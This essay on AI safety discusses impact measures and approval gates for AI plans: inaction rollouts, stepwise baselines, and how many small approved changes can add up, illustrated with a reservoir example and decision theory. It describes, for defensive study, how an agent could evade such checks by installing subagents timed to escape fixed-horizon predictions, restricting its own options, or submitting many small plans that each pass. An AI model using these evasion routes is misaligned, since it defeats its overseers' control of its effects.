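2. Run both branches forward with no further action by the AI system.
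3. Work out, at every later time, what is still possible in each branch.
4. Average these values over time, with less weight on the distant future, and compare the two averages.

Since $s_t^{(k)}$ is the state at step $t$ if the AI system acted for $k$ steps and then stopped, the two branches at $j$ steps after the plan are $s_{t+j}^{(t)}$ and $s_{t+j}^{(t-1)}$. Let $V_x(s)$ be the value of state $s$ by some standard $x$. For relative reachability, each $x$ is a state and $V_x$ is how easily the agent can reach it. For attainable utility, each $x$ is a goal and $V_x$ is how well the agent could pursue it. The *rollout values* of the two branches are:

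$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\, V_x\big(s_{t+j}^{(t)}\big) \qquad RV_x(s'_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\, V_x\big(s_{t+j}^{(t-1)}\big)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1. The deviation is then:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $w_x$ is the weight of each standard, and $f$ determines whether gains count as well as losses.

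Suppose a plan puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later. The only standard is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Without the plan, the vase stays whole forever and the rollout value is 1. With the plan, it is whole only at $j = 0$ and $j = 1$, so the rollout value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. The deviation is 0.81. Without rollouts it would have been 0, because the vase is whole in both worlds when the plan ends.

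Turner and colleagues also used rollouts but compared the branches at only one later time. This is simpler to compute, but it misses any effect that comes after that time. In the example, both vases would still be whole if the branches were compared one step ahead.

The discount creates a milder version of the same problem. A vase that breaks after $j$ steps adds $\gamma^j to the deviation, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a vase that breaks after 22 steps adds only about 0.098. A gate with a threshold of 0.1 would block a plan that breaks the vase in two steps but pass one that breaks it in 22. Averaging also lets an early gain cancel a later loss. Armstrong proposed a stricter version that prevents this by applying $f$ to the difference at each time and averaging afterwards. For a gate, it may be simplest to drop the average and block any plan whose difference ever exceeds the threshold. At the reservoir,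 the branches with and without the pump stand at 96 and 98 after the second cycle and at 93 and 97 after the third. The difference of 4 after the third cycle exceeds the threshold of 3, so predicting two cycles past the installation is enough to block the pump.

Chance events complicate the comparison. Suppose that a visitor may come into the room and knock over a vase, whatever the agent does. If the visitor comes in only one branch, the resulting difference is not an effect of the plan. The evaluator needs the same chance events in both branches, which is easy to arrange in a simulation by fixing the random numbers, but it is unclear how to arrange it anywhere else.

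An idle AI system is also harder to define outside a simulation. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that toy environments usually have an action that does nothing, but in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined". She named this as a possible obstacle to using such measures in realistic settings.

### Paying once for a harm that is still avoidable

An inaction rollout predicts what would happen if the AI system abandoned its work as soon as the plan ended. Many sensible plans look bad on that assumption, because the AI system would normally clean up afterwards.

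*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows the difficulty with a small formal model of the front-door example. When the agent leaves for the store, the wind knocks over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout includes the wind and the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty whether or not it closes the door a moment later. Once it is outside, the broken vase is part of the default, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving the door open. An inaction baseline that runs from the start compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, although four of its five authors had favored the stepwise one in their earlier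 paper on relative reachability because it avoids undesirable offsetting.

Vika's red-light example has the same structure but higher stakes. An agent has to drive along a straight road. Once it accelerates, the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout at the start includes the collision, so the agent receives a penalty for it when it accelerates. By the time the agent reaches the light, the collision is the default. Driving on brings no further penalty, and stopping would probably bring one because it departs from the default.

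In the comments, Armstrong suggested that the example shows why an impact measure must take into account what things are, since killing a pedestrian is bad but scaring a pigeon off the road is fine. Vika replied that the deviation measure should distinguish the pedestrian from the pigeon, while the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo the delayed effect in either case. She seems to be right, because a better deviation measure would penalize the agent more for accelerating but still give it no reason to brake.

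A gate has a slightly different problem when a plan omits a later step. Suppose the AI system wants to open a sluice for one cycle to flush out sediment, and the open sluice loses 1 extra unit per cycle. If the plan says only "open the sluice", the rollout shows a shortfall of 1, 2, 3 and then 4 units, and the gate blocks it, which is inconvenient but safe. If someone overrides the gate because the AI system obviously intends to close the sluice later, the open sluice becomes part of the next baseline. Leaving it open then has a deviation of 0. Closing it would raise the water level above the baseline by 1 unit per cycle, so a gate that counts differences in both directions would block the closing.

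In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner and colleagues argue that researchers need to design new rollout policies to account for delayed effects properly. An evaluator could predict what the AI system intends to do next instead of assuming that it stops, but would then be relying on plans that nobody has approved and that the system may never propose. It is probably better to make the AI system submit the opening and the closing as one plan. The shortfall then stays at 1 unit, and the approval covers both steps.

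### Paying repeatedly for ordinary corrections

On a winding road, a car will crash at the next bend if the agent driving it does nothing. Each turn of the wheel replaces a predicted crash with a different future, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize the agent each time it steers. The penalty is especially heavy if the measure counts gains as well as losses, because preventing a crash then counts as much as causing one. Krakovna raised this problem in the comments on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, calling it a general issue with inaction rollouts that needs fixing. The ordinary inaction baseline doesn't penalize the steering, at least if the car was parked at the start.

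The reservoir valve from the previous section is similar to the steering wheel example. Each plan to keep the valve shut differs from the idle world by the 50 units that would otherwise escape, so a gate that counts differences in both directions blocks it. With a penalty instead of a gate, the AI system would be penalized for 500 units over ten cycles, even though the reservoir never held more than 100 and the valve never opened.

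A safe default such as "keep the valve shut" removes these penalties. It has to replace inaction both as the step that the baseline substitutes for the plan and as the policy that the rollouts follow afterwards. Using different policies for the two creates a loophole for an agent that builds another agent.

### Plans that install another agent

Armstrong's post is mainly about this kind of agent. He calls the second agent a *subagent* and uses it to argue against the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the subagent exists, the first agent does nothing at every step. The baseline is the world in which the first agent did nothing at the latest step, which is what happened, so the actual and baseline states are identical and the penalty is zero. The subagent can do as it likes, as long as the first agent remains able to do nothing. This holds exactly in a world without chance events, whatever deviation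 measure is used.

The pump at the reservoir is a simple subagent in this sense, and the argument applies equally to a scheduled program or a standing order with a supplier. It requires only that the process keep running while the AI system is idle.

Krakovna replied that the argument works only without rollouts, and that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, with or without a subagent. With rollouts, the evaluator predicts what the subagent will do and counts those actions when the first agent builds the subagent. The designer still has to give the attainable-utility measure goals that the subagent's activity would affect. One of her examples is a goal that rewards every state except the one just before the agent built the subagent. This goal is never met in an idle world without the subagent but is met in a world where the subagent is active, so building the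 subagent brings a penalty.

Armstrong replied that choosing such goals requires a general way to identify subagents, which he suspected was impossible. Krakovna disagreed, because the designer only has to recognize the starting state and can treat all other states alike. Armstrong also argued that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the work without one. The agent is penalized only once for building the subagent, which can then control its effects very finely, so building it might carry the smallest penalty of any way to do something useful. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and added that the winding-road problem makes this worse, because an agent that would be penalized for every turn of the wheel can build a subagent to drive and be penalized only once.

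Armstrong's second answer matters less for a gate than for a penalty. A gate doesn't compare plans, so a subagent whose predicted effects exceed the threshold fails even if every alternative is worse. A subagent whose predicted effects stay just below the threshold passes, and the gate never checks its actions again, so the result depends entirely on whether the prediction was right.

Armstrong's longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, describes how an agent could make the prediction wrong. The agent moves around a grid and can assemble a subagent from three nearby pieces. The measure uses a single goal, reaching a red button. The agent programs the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns and then act freely. The agent's own route to the button does not change during those turns, so a comparison one step ahead finds no impact. A longer wait would defeat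 any prediction with a fixed horizon in the same way.

To get around longer rollouts, the agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's ability to reach the button only while the agent follows the policy that the rollouts assume. As soon as the agent does anything else, the subagent is free of this restriction. If the rollouts assume some active policy while the baseline still assumes inaction, the agent can stay idle, which keeps the later penalties at zero and also frees the subagent. Using the same policy in both places closes this loophole. If the rollouts also assume inaction, an idle agent is following the assumed policy, so the subagent remains under some restriction.

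Even then, the restriction is weaker than the original one, because attainable utility limits what the agent is *able* to do but only what the subagent actually *does*. Armstrong illustrates this with the ordinary inaction baseline and a measure that penalizes only gains in ability. The agent starts eight moves from the red button and receives a penalty if it gets any closer. The subagent can walk past the button without a penalty, because the agent is still eight moves away. Counting the subagent's abilities too would require defining what it could have done instead, and Armstrong points out that the subagent might be as simple as a rolling boulder, which has no alternatives.

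Armstrong worked out these cases by reasoning about grid worlds, which is easy to get wrong. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, said he had been totally wrong about what relative reachability does in one example because he had missed part of the definition. The basic argument, that an idle agent is identical to its own stepwise baseline, is simple enough not to need an experiment. The claims about conditional programs are less certain, since they depend on the agent predicting the evaluator's calculations very well.

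According to Armstrong's analysis, an agent gains nothing by using a subagent if the measure tracks facts about the world instead of the agent's abilities, and the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. Such a measure counts a change in the air pressure in Dhaka or the level of a reservoir, whoever causes it. With the pump running, the reservoir's level after the eleventh cycle is 20 units below the inaction baseline, even though the AI system has been idle for ten cycles.

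### Giving up options to lower the penalty

Armstrong also claimed that these penalties are *time-inconsistent*, meaning that an agent would accept a loss now to restrict its own choices later. In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty for changing how quickly it could reach a red one. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red button, while the long route takes 46 steps and stays at least 7 squares away.

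Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a while without directly losing any reward. Without southward moves, it can't reach the red button quickly from anywhere on the short route. It incurs one penalty for imposing the ban and then walks the short route with no further penalties, which can leave it better off than taking either route without the ban. The ban only removes a move toward the red button that the robot had no reason to make but that the measure counted as possible.

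Armstrong first presented this as a flaw in the stepwise inaction baseline, which resets at every turn, but the same trick works with the initial-state and inaction baselines. A follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020), concluded that the problem arises because the measure optimizes over the agent's own future policies, not because the baseline keeps resetting. Attainable utility is the most reward that the agent could get by *any* policy, so removing a policy can change that maximum. If the measure doesn't depend on the agent's available actions, the stepwise penalty is just a function of the previous state and the current one. That makes it an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximizes an ordinary reward has no reason to restrict its later choices.

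Armstrong qualified this conclusion, saying that such an agent is only "kinda" time-consistent. One can describe the restricted robot as being in a special state where going south has the same effect as some other action, instead of removing "go south" from its list of actions. The list then never changes, and the robot is technically consistent, but it still seeks out the special state for the same reason as before. A commenter on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* also questioned whether an agent can have an unpenalized action, such as breaking its own legs, that its world model leaves out. If the model includes the action, the robot may be penalized for it.

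An approver can solve this problem by changing what the gate measures, but not by changing the baseline. Suppose a gate measures how much water the AI system can draw. A plan to give up its access to the main valve might then make later plans look safer. People often want the system to give up access, but the reservoir is no safer if the system first left a script running that opens the valve every night. A gate that measures the predicted water level includes the script's effect whether or not the system still has access.

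### Questions about a plan that leaves something running

Delegation of this kind is already routine. The programmer Simon Willison describes the simplest use of subagents in coding tools, in which the main agent pauses while a subagent explores the code and reports back. The pause is innocuous, but it matches the situation in Armstrong's argument. While the main agent waits, a stepwise comparison of its own actions gives zero, whatever the subagent is doing.

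An evaluator who sees that a plan will leave a program, a machine, a contract or another agent at work should therefore ask some questions before approving it:

- **What will it do if the AI system never acts again?** The prediction should run until the process ends or its effects stop growing. If the process has no end, the plan can set an expiry date, so that somebody has to propose it again.
- **Does its behavior depend on what the AI system does next?** If so, a prediction with an idle AI system covers only one case, and the evaluator also needs one in which the AI system carries on with its work.
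- **Will its own actions go through the gate?** A subagent that submits each of its plans for approval can start with a small allowance. If it acts without approval, the evaluator has to count everything it might do as an effect of the present plan.
- **Does the plan rely on a later step to prevent harm?** That step should be part of the same plan, as closing the sluice was, or somebody other than the AI system should be responsible for it.
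- **Who can stop it, and how would they know that they should?** Once the process is part of the baseline, a stepwise gate won't flag it, so someone has to watch the water level itself.

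## Working out whether small approved changes can add up

Even if an evaluator correctly predicts the effects of every plan and approves only plans that change very little, the world can still change a great deal. How much it can change depends mainly on how many plans are approved and whether their effects point in the same direction.

### A limit on the total change

The relation between stepwise readings and the total change follows from Krakovna and colleagues' definitions in a few lines of algebra, though they do not work it out themselves. Let $T$ be a fixed date no earlier than the end of the last plan, and let $W_k$ be the world at that date if the AI system carries out plans 1 to $k$ and then does nothing. In the notation for the baselines, $W_k = s_T^{(k)}$. So $W_0$ is the inaction baseline, and $W_n$ is the world with all $n$ plans carried out.

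The worlds $W_{k-1}$ and $W_k$ share the first $k-1$ plans and differ only in plan $k$, so comparing them applies the stepwise inaction baseline to plan $k$, with a rollout to date $T$. A gate with threshold $\tau$ passes the plan if $d(W_k; W_{k-1}) \le \tau$.

The algebra also needs the *triangle inequality*, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

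$$d(z; x) \le d(z; y) + d(y; x)$$

Using it once for each intermediate world gives:

$$d(W_n; W_0) \le \sum_{k=1}^{n} d(W_k; W_{k-1}) \le n\tau$$

The left side is the total change, measured from the inaction baseline. The sum in the middle adds up the changes that a per-step gate already measures. So $n$ approved plans can change the world by at most $n$ times the limit for one plan.

The deviation measures in the gridworld experiments all obey the triangle inequality. Relative reachability and attainable utility obey it because they average differences in value, and the loss between the first world and the last can't exceed the sum of the losses along the way. This also holds if the measure counts gains as well as losses. Unreachability obeys it because if an agent can get from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, it can get from the first to the third.

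For relative reachability, $n\tau$ soon stops being a limit. In a world of 1,000 states, a gate with a threshold of 0.05 could pass 19 plans in a row that each make a different 50 states unreachable, leaving the agent able to reach only 50.

Some measures that look natural don't satisfy the inequality. With squared differences, ten steps of 1 unit in the same direction score 1 each, for a sum of 10, but the total change scores 100. A rule that scores any difference below 3 units as 0 is worse, because the scores of such small steps always sum to 0, however large the total change is.

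The comparisons also have to use the same date. Krakovna and colleagues use discounted rollouts that start a new average with each plan, so successive readings cover different future periods and don't chain together exactly. The world $W_k$ predicted to result from one plan also has to be the baseline for the next. Surprises between approvals make the two differ, and prediction errors add up along with the changes. If each reading can be too low by 0.5 units, ten plans under a threshold of 3 can change the world by up to 35 units instead of 30.

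### The reservoir after ten plans

Ten cycles at the reservoir, where serious harm begins at 70 units, go as follows:

| Cycle | Level | Level if the AI system had done nothing | Stepwise reading for the latest plan | Total drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 99 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 85 | 95 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 73 | 91 | 2 | 18 |
| 10 | 70 | 90 | 2 | 20 |

All ten plans pass with either per-step baseline, and the tenth brings the level to 70. The gate allows a total change of up to 30 units over ten plans, and the AI system used less than that.

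At cycle 10, the fixed date, $W_0$ has 90 units of water, $W_1$ has 88, and so on down to $W_{10}$ with 70. Each neighboring pair differs by 2. Because every change is a decrease, the total difference of 20 units is exactly the sum of the ten per-step readings.

A longer rollout helped with the automatic pump but doesn't help here, because each draw has its full effect at once. The difference between the branches stays at 2 units however far ahead the evaluator looks. The rollouts do show when the harm would occur, but the gate doesn't use that information. Left alone, the reservoir would reach 70 units in cycle 30. Each draw brings that forward by two cycles, so ten draws bring it forward to cycle 10.

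Lowering the threshold mostly delays the decline. With a threshold of 1, the AI system could draw 1 unit per cycle, and the level would reach 70 in cycle 15. If the system could submit two plans per cycle, the level would reach 70 in cycle 10, as before.

### The gate's lack of memory

A penalty with the same stepwise baseline uses the same ten readings but adds them up. With a weight of $\beta$, the agent loses $2\beta$ points for each draw and $20\beta$ for all ten. By the triangle inequality, the sum of the penalties is at least $\beta$ times the total change if later penalties count as much as earlier ones. So an agent that plans ahead has to account for the total change, even though no single comparison measures it.

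This can affect what the agent does. Suppose $\beta = 1$, and the agent could lose 15 points once to build a pipe to a nearby river, which would do the same job as the ten draws. A penalized agent would lose 20 points by making the draws, so it builds the pipe. Under a gate, the agent loses no points for the draws, so it leaves the pipe unbuilt and drains the reservoir.

The gate compares each reading with the threshold and then discards it. By cycle 10, it has measured all 20 units correctly but kept no record of them. Without that record, a per-step baseline lets large changes through a gate, and its good results in experiments with penalties don't carry over to gates. A gate that measures from the start still counts earlier changes, because its baseline doesn't move.

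A penalty doesn't guarantee a full reservoir either. If each draw earns 5 points and there is no pipe, the agent still gains 3 points per draw after the penalty and has no reason to stop at 70 units. Someone has to set the penalty high enough to deter drift. The summed penalty can also overstate the change. If the agent takes 2 units and returns them later, a measure that counts gains as well as losses adds up to 4, although the level is back where it was.

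### Changes that cancel

One hundred steps of 1 unit in the same direction cover 100 units. If each step instead goes in an independent random direction, most of the movement cancels. The expected squared distance is then the sum of the squared step lengths, because the cross terms average to zero. For 100 steps of 1 unit, that sum is 100, so the typical distance is about 10 units.

Across many unrelated plans, side effects that have nothing to do with the task may behave like this. But plans for one task usually need the same resources. The ten draws all lowered the water level because the AI system needed water every time.

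Even a modest bias outweighs random movement over enough plans. Suppose each plan moves some quantity by 1 unit, down with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. After 100 plans, the expected fall is 20 units, about twice the typical random movement. After 10,000 plans, the expected fall is 2,000 units, while the typical random movement is only about 100.

### Harm that grows faster than change

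The limit of $n\tau$ applies to the amount of change. It would also limit harm if each unit of change did at most a fixed amount of harm, but harm often rises steeply near some level.

At cycle 10, the world with nine plans has 72 units of water and the world with ten has 70. If serious harm starts at 70 units, the first nine plans look harmless at that date and the tenth seems to cause all the harm. At cycle 20, the fifth plan is already enough to reach that threshold. The plan that gets blamed therefore depends on the date, even though the reading for each plan is 2. An evaluator who has seen several draws do no harm also has what seems like good evidence for approving another.

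The same thing happens when harm rises smoothly. Suppose the harm equals the square of the total drawn. The first 2 units do 4 units of harm. The last 2 raise the total from 18 to 20 and do 76 (400 minus 324). Multiplying the first plan's harm by ten gives 40, a tenth of the true total. A penalty of 2 points for every draw also wrongly treats each draw as equally harmful.

### When approvals cannot add up to a loss

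Large total change is not always bad. Building a factory, for example, is meant to change the site a great deal. Suppose the evaluator has one consistent ranking of whole outcomes and approves plan $k$ only if $W_k$ ranks above $W_{k-1}$. Then $W_1$ ranks above $W_0$, $W_2$ above $W_1$, and so on, so the evaluator ranks $W_n$ above $W_0$ however much the world has changed.

In the reservoir example, such an evaluator would consider whether the first plan's 2 units of water now are worth reaching the danger level two cycles sooner. If they aren't, it would reject the plan, even though the level is still near 100.

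The guarantee rules out a series of approvals that leaves the evaluator wishing it had approved nothing, provided that the evaluator's predictions are right. It doesn't ensure the best outcome, because an evaluator can approve ten real improvements and then find that they have used up the land needed for something better.

So drift can leave the evaluator worse off only if at least one of the conditions fails. An ordinary gate fails one by design, because it tolerates small losses of up to $\tau$ each, and $n$ of them can add up to $n\tau$. A separate check by critics that each plan is useful doesn't solve this, because every plan can be useful and cause only a small loss while nobody weighs the total benefit against the total loss.

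An evaluator can also ignore some features of the outcome, so it may approve only improvements in what it measures while everything else gets worse without limit. Or its ranking may change over time, for example if its idea of a normal water level falls along with the recent level. The remaining possibility is that its judgments are inconsistent, so that it prefers each step to the one before but prefers the start to the end. Philosophers and economists have studied this kind of inconsistency closely.

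### The self-torturer

The standard example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), in which a person accepts a long series of tiny increases in pain in exchange for money. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) call her Alice in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*. She carries a machine that gives her a constant electric current. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and Alice first tries them out for as long as she likes. She can tell distant settings apart but feels no difference between neighboring ones.

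She is then allowed to turn the dial up by one setting each week in exchange for $10,000, but she can never turn it back. At every setting she seems to have a good reason to go on, because the next one feels no worse and brings more money. At setting 1,000 she has $10 million and is in such pain that she would give all the money back to return to 0.

Alice is in much the same position as the evaluator at the reservoir. Going on looks better each time she compares her state with the previous one, but comparing it with the start shows that she should have stopped long ago. Quinn's answer was that an earlier decision should govern some later choices, so Alice should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

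Voorhoeve and Binmore think Quinn's description contradicts itself. Suppose Alice records how she feels many times at each setting, and two settings count as feeling the same only if the records show the same spread of answers. If all neighboring settings felt the same, setting 1 would feel like setting 0, setting 2 like setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, which would then be painless. So at least one step must make a difference, though it may be a small one, such as a rise in the chance of slight discomfort from 18% to 19%.

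They compare Alice to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. The meter can't detect most small increases, but if the voltage keeps rising, the reading must eventually change from 0 to 1. A crude water gauge would likewise show the reservoir falling sooner or later. An evaluator's instruments can therefore be quite coarse without causing drift, as long as the evaluator keeps checking the reading itself. Drift comes from comparing only neighboring levels and treating every small difference as zero.

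The philosopher Erik Carlson revised the puzzle to drop the claim that Alice feels no difference. In his version, she knows that each step may hurt slightly more, but she thinks $10,000 easily outweighs the extra pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore identify her reasoning as *similarity-based decision-making*, which the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had studied. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the first respect and decide by the second.

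One of their examples concerns three job applicants who score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. The employer treats a difference of 1 as no difference. The first and second applicants therefore seem equally intelligent, and the employer picks the first for experience. For the same reason, the employer prefers the second to the third. But the first and third differ clearly in both qualities, so the employer goes by intelligence, the more important one, and picks the third. Each choice is easy to defend, but together the three choices form a cycle.

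Tversky produced such circles in experiments by arranging options so that neighboring ones differed very little in the most important respect. When he told participants that their choices were circular, they typically thought they had made a mistake. But Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that people may still feel drawn to the same choices when they see the same pairs again. Warning an evaluator about drift is therefore unlikely to be enough.

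The proposed remedy is for Alice to compare every setting with one fixed, distant setting, such as 0. She asks how much money she would need at setting 0 to be as well off as she would be at setting $n$. Suppose she would need $60,000 to match setting 11 but would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749. Then setting 11 is better. Each setting gets a single number, so the ranking can't be circular. She should assess the settings out of order, since the small steps might otherwise tempt her again.

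The fixed setting works like a cumulative baseline, but it has a weakness at the start of a task, when Alice may ignore the differences between it and settings very close to 0, as she did before. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing those settings with one farther away. An approver in the second cycle could similarly ask what the reservoir would look like after fifty such plans.

Unlike most evaluators, Alice knows exactly what she is trading and bears all the pain herself. The evaluator at the reservoir may never have seen a low water level, and the people who would suffer from it may live downstream. Asking for a comparison with the start would make that evaluator's judgments more consistent, but the evaluator wouldn't learn from it how bad 70 units is.

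### Small decisions by many people

In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn described a similar problem in markets, which he called the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s it was the only reliable way to get there in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people traveled by car, bus or plane whenever they could. The line didn't earn enough to continue and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters.

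Kahn argued that a hundred customers may each choose $x$, and the market may respond with $X = 100x$, even though the same customers would have voted against $X$ if asked. Each rail traveler decided about one trip, and the railway alone decided about the line, without anyone asking the travelers whether they wanted that outcome.

The biologist William Odum applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). He reports that Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 without anyone having planned it, as owners converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. In the Florida Everglades, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami's drinking water one by one. Together, these additions reduced the flow of water into the national park and encouraged unusually destructive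 fires. Nobody had chosen either result, and Odum saw no clear way to reverse the damage.

The problem in these cases is more that people ignored some features than that they judged inconsistently. A traveler who takes the car on a sunny day has no reason to count the value of a train that still runs in a snowstorm. But neither Kahn nor Odum proves that people would have chosen differently. The commuters' dismay suggests it but doesn't show they would have paid enough to keep the line open, and Odum says only that the public would "probably" have supported preserving the wetlands.

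Unlike the travelers, an approver who sees every AI plan can ask about $X$ directly. That advantage disappears if a different reviewer handles each plan, or if a language model reviews each one with no record of the others, because nobody then considers the plans' combined effect.

Odum thought that higher authorities should consider the whole, but he didn't expect it to happen often. He wrote that agencies leave decisions to lower levels by default, and that it is much easier for a planner to decide about one tract of land than to make a policy for a whole region. If a company puts one person in charge of the combined effect of its changes, that person may also spend most days approving individual plans.

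### Majority votes on a moving status quo

If several reviewers decide by majority vote, their decisions can be inconsistent even when each reviewer is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three reviewers vote on three plans, and each votes for any plan that benefits them:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | passes 2 to 1 |
| Plan 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | passes 2 to 1 |
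| Plan 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | passes 2 to 1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | everyone is worse off |

After thirty rounds of these three plans, each reviewer has lost 30, even though a majority supported every plan. The three columns could also be three criteria, such as cost, speed and safety, if a single evaluator scores each plan on all three and passes any plan that improves two of them.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) models outcomes as points in a space of at least two dimensions, where voters prefer whichever point is closer to their own favorite. It proves that, except in rare, symmetrical cases, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Whoever controls the agenda can therefore choose the final outcome by proposing the right intermediate steps. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities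 in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to much more general preferences and shows that the votes can even end at outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

A gate that compares each plan with the latest state works like the voting procedure that gives an agenda setter the most power, in which each new proposal faces the winner of the last vote and the voters don't know what comes next. But McKelvey's result doesn't specify how many steps the setter needs to reach a chosen outcome, and *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows that the setter can need a great many.

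The argument uses a circle called the *yolk*. A median line has no more than half of the voters' favorite points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its center is roughly the middle of the voters' opinions. If the yolk's radius $r$ is zero, the majority behaves like a single consistent voter whose favorite point is the center, and no series of votes can move the outcome away from it. Otherwise, each vote can move the outcome away from the center by at most $2r$. A series of $k$ votes that starts at distance $d$ from the center therefore ends no farther from it than $d + 2kr$.

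The agenda setter can approach that maximum only by making proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other, which a limit on the size of each step prevents. For a yolk of radius 1 and steps of at most 6 units, Feld and colleagues report that one vote can reach a distance of 4 from a distance of 2, but only 10.58 from 10 and 30.20 from 30. In these figures, each vote adds at most 12 to the square of the distance. A hundred votes that start at 10 could therefore reach about 36, compared with 210 without the limit.

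This result is much better than the reservoir's, where the distance could grow by the full threshold at every step. The voters reject any step that a majority dislikes, while a gate with a threshold lets small losses through. A limit on each step is therefore more useful when the evaluator also requires each step to be an improvement.

The order of the votes matters too. Under ordinary parliamentary rules, the original status quo enters the voting last, so the surviving proposal still has to beat it. The outcome then can't be more than $2r$ farther from the center than the status quo, however many votes came before. In the example with three reviewers, all three would choose the starting point over the result of the three plans in a final vote.

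Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in practice, partly because elections and legislatures have many voters. This is probably less reassuring for a panel that reviews AI plans, because a panel of three can easily have a large yolk. But their agenda setter has to know every voter's preferences and needs voters to support proposals they barely prefer. If reviewers demand a clear improvement before they approve anything, the setter's power shrinks considerably.

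### Planning models selected for plans that pass

An AI planning model can come to resemble McKelvey's agenda setter without intending to steer the outcome. If developers train it on past approvals, or if it writes fifty plans and submits the one most likely to pass, it gradually learns what the evaluator accepts. Incomplete information about the evaluator's preferences is enough, as long as it improves the model's chances of approval.

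This kind of selection makes side effects less likely to cancel out. Suppose half of the candidate plans lower the water level slightly and half raise it, and the evaluator scores only their usefulness. If the plans that use water tend to be slightly more useful, each selection will favor them. If 60% of the selected plans lower the level, that is enough to produce the steady fall in the earlier example, even though no single plan looks unusual.

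It also makes ignoring small differences less safe. Voorhoeve and Binmore defend this shortcut as a reasonable way to save effort, because most situations aren't designed to exploit it. When a situation is designed to exploit it, they think using the shortcut is a mistake if a reliable alternative doesn't take too much effort. Training a planning model to get approvals could accidentally create a situation that exploits the shortcut, because the model could learn to submit many small draws that pass instead of one large draw that doesn't.

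The voting models show only what a well-informed proposer could do, so finding out how strong this effect is in current systems requires empirical work.

### Failing gradually

Some researchers expect AI to go wrong mainly in this gradual way. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argued in a forum discussion with Turner that the world would more likely "drift off the rails" over months or years than fail all at once. In the bad outcome he considered most likely, AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, and people depend more on AI while understanding less. He compared believing that people would never let this happen to believing that wars and slow environmental disasters should never happen.

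Christiano doubted that limiting impact would help. He argued that people want AI systems to help them manage a rapidly changing world, which means having large effects, and he didn't see in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones. Turner replied that a good measure would keep each AI system's impact small, and that several such systems together shouldn't have more impact than the sum of their individual budgets. This is the same kind of limit as $n\tau$, applied to systems instead of plans. It rules out extra impact from combining systems, but with enough systems the sum can still be enormous.

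Turner later listed gradual drift among reasons for pessimism about impact measures, writing that it wasn't clear how such measures would prevent it. He either agreed with each reason on the list or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise it.

Both men were giving informal judgments in forum posts, without data on how likely either kind of failure is. But Christiano's scenario points to a difficulty that is absent from the reservoir example, where the evaluator always knows the water level and can predict the next one, so comparing it with the starting level would reveal the problem at once. If people no longer understand what is changing around them, they can't predict $W_{k-1}$ or $W_k$ with any confidence, and they may not know which quantity they should have been adding up.

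## Keeping a running account of all approved changes

A per-step gate keeps no record of the changes it has already approved. The obvious remedy is a *cumulative account*, a running record of the change that all approved plans have caused, measured from a fixed reference point. The gate passes a new plan only if the total stays within a cap, though an evaluator has to estimate much of that total.

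### Setting up the account

An evaluator can build the account in six steps:

1. Choose the quantities to track. For the reservoir, the water level is enough. An office might need money spent, records deleted, and the number of people and programs with access to each system.
2. Fix the reference point. Someone has to measure every quantity before the first plan runs and write down the values, because nobody can go back and measure them later.
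3. Estimate the no-AI course, which is how each quantity would have moved without the AI system. The reservoir would have lost 1 unit per cycle.
4. Record the predicted effect of each plan at approval and its measured effect afterward.
5. Set the cap, preferably before anyone has a plan that needs the room.
6. Test each new plan against what remains.

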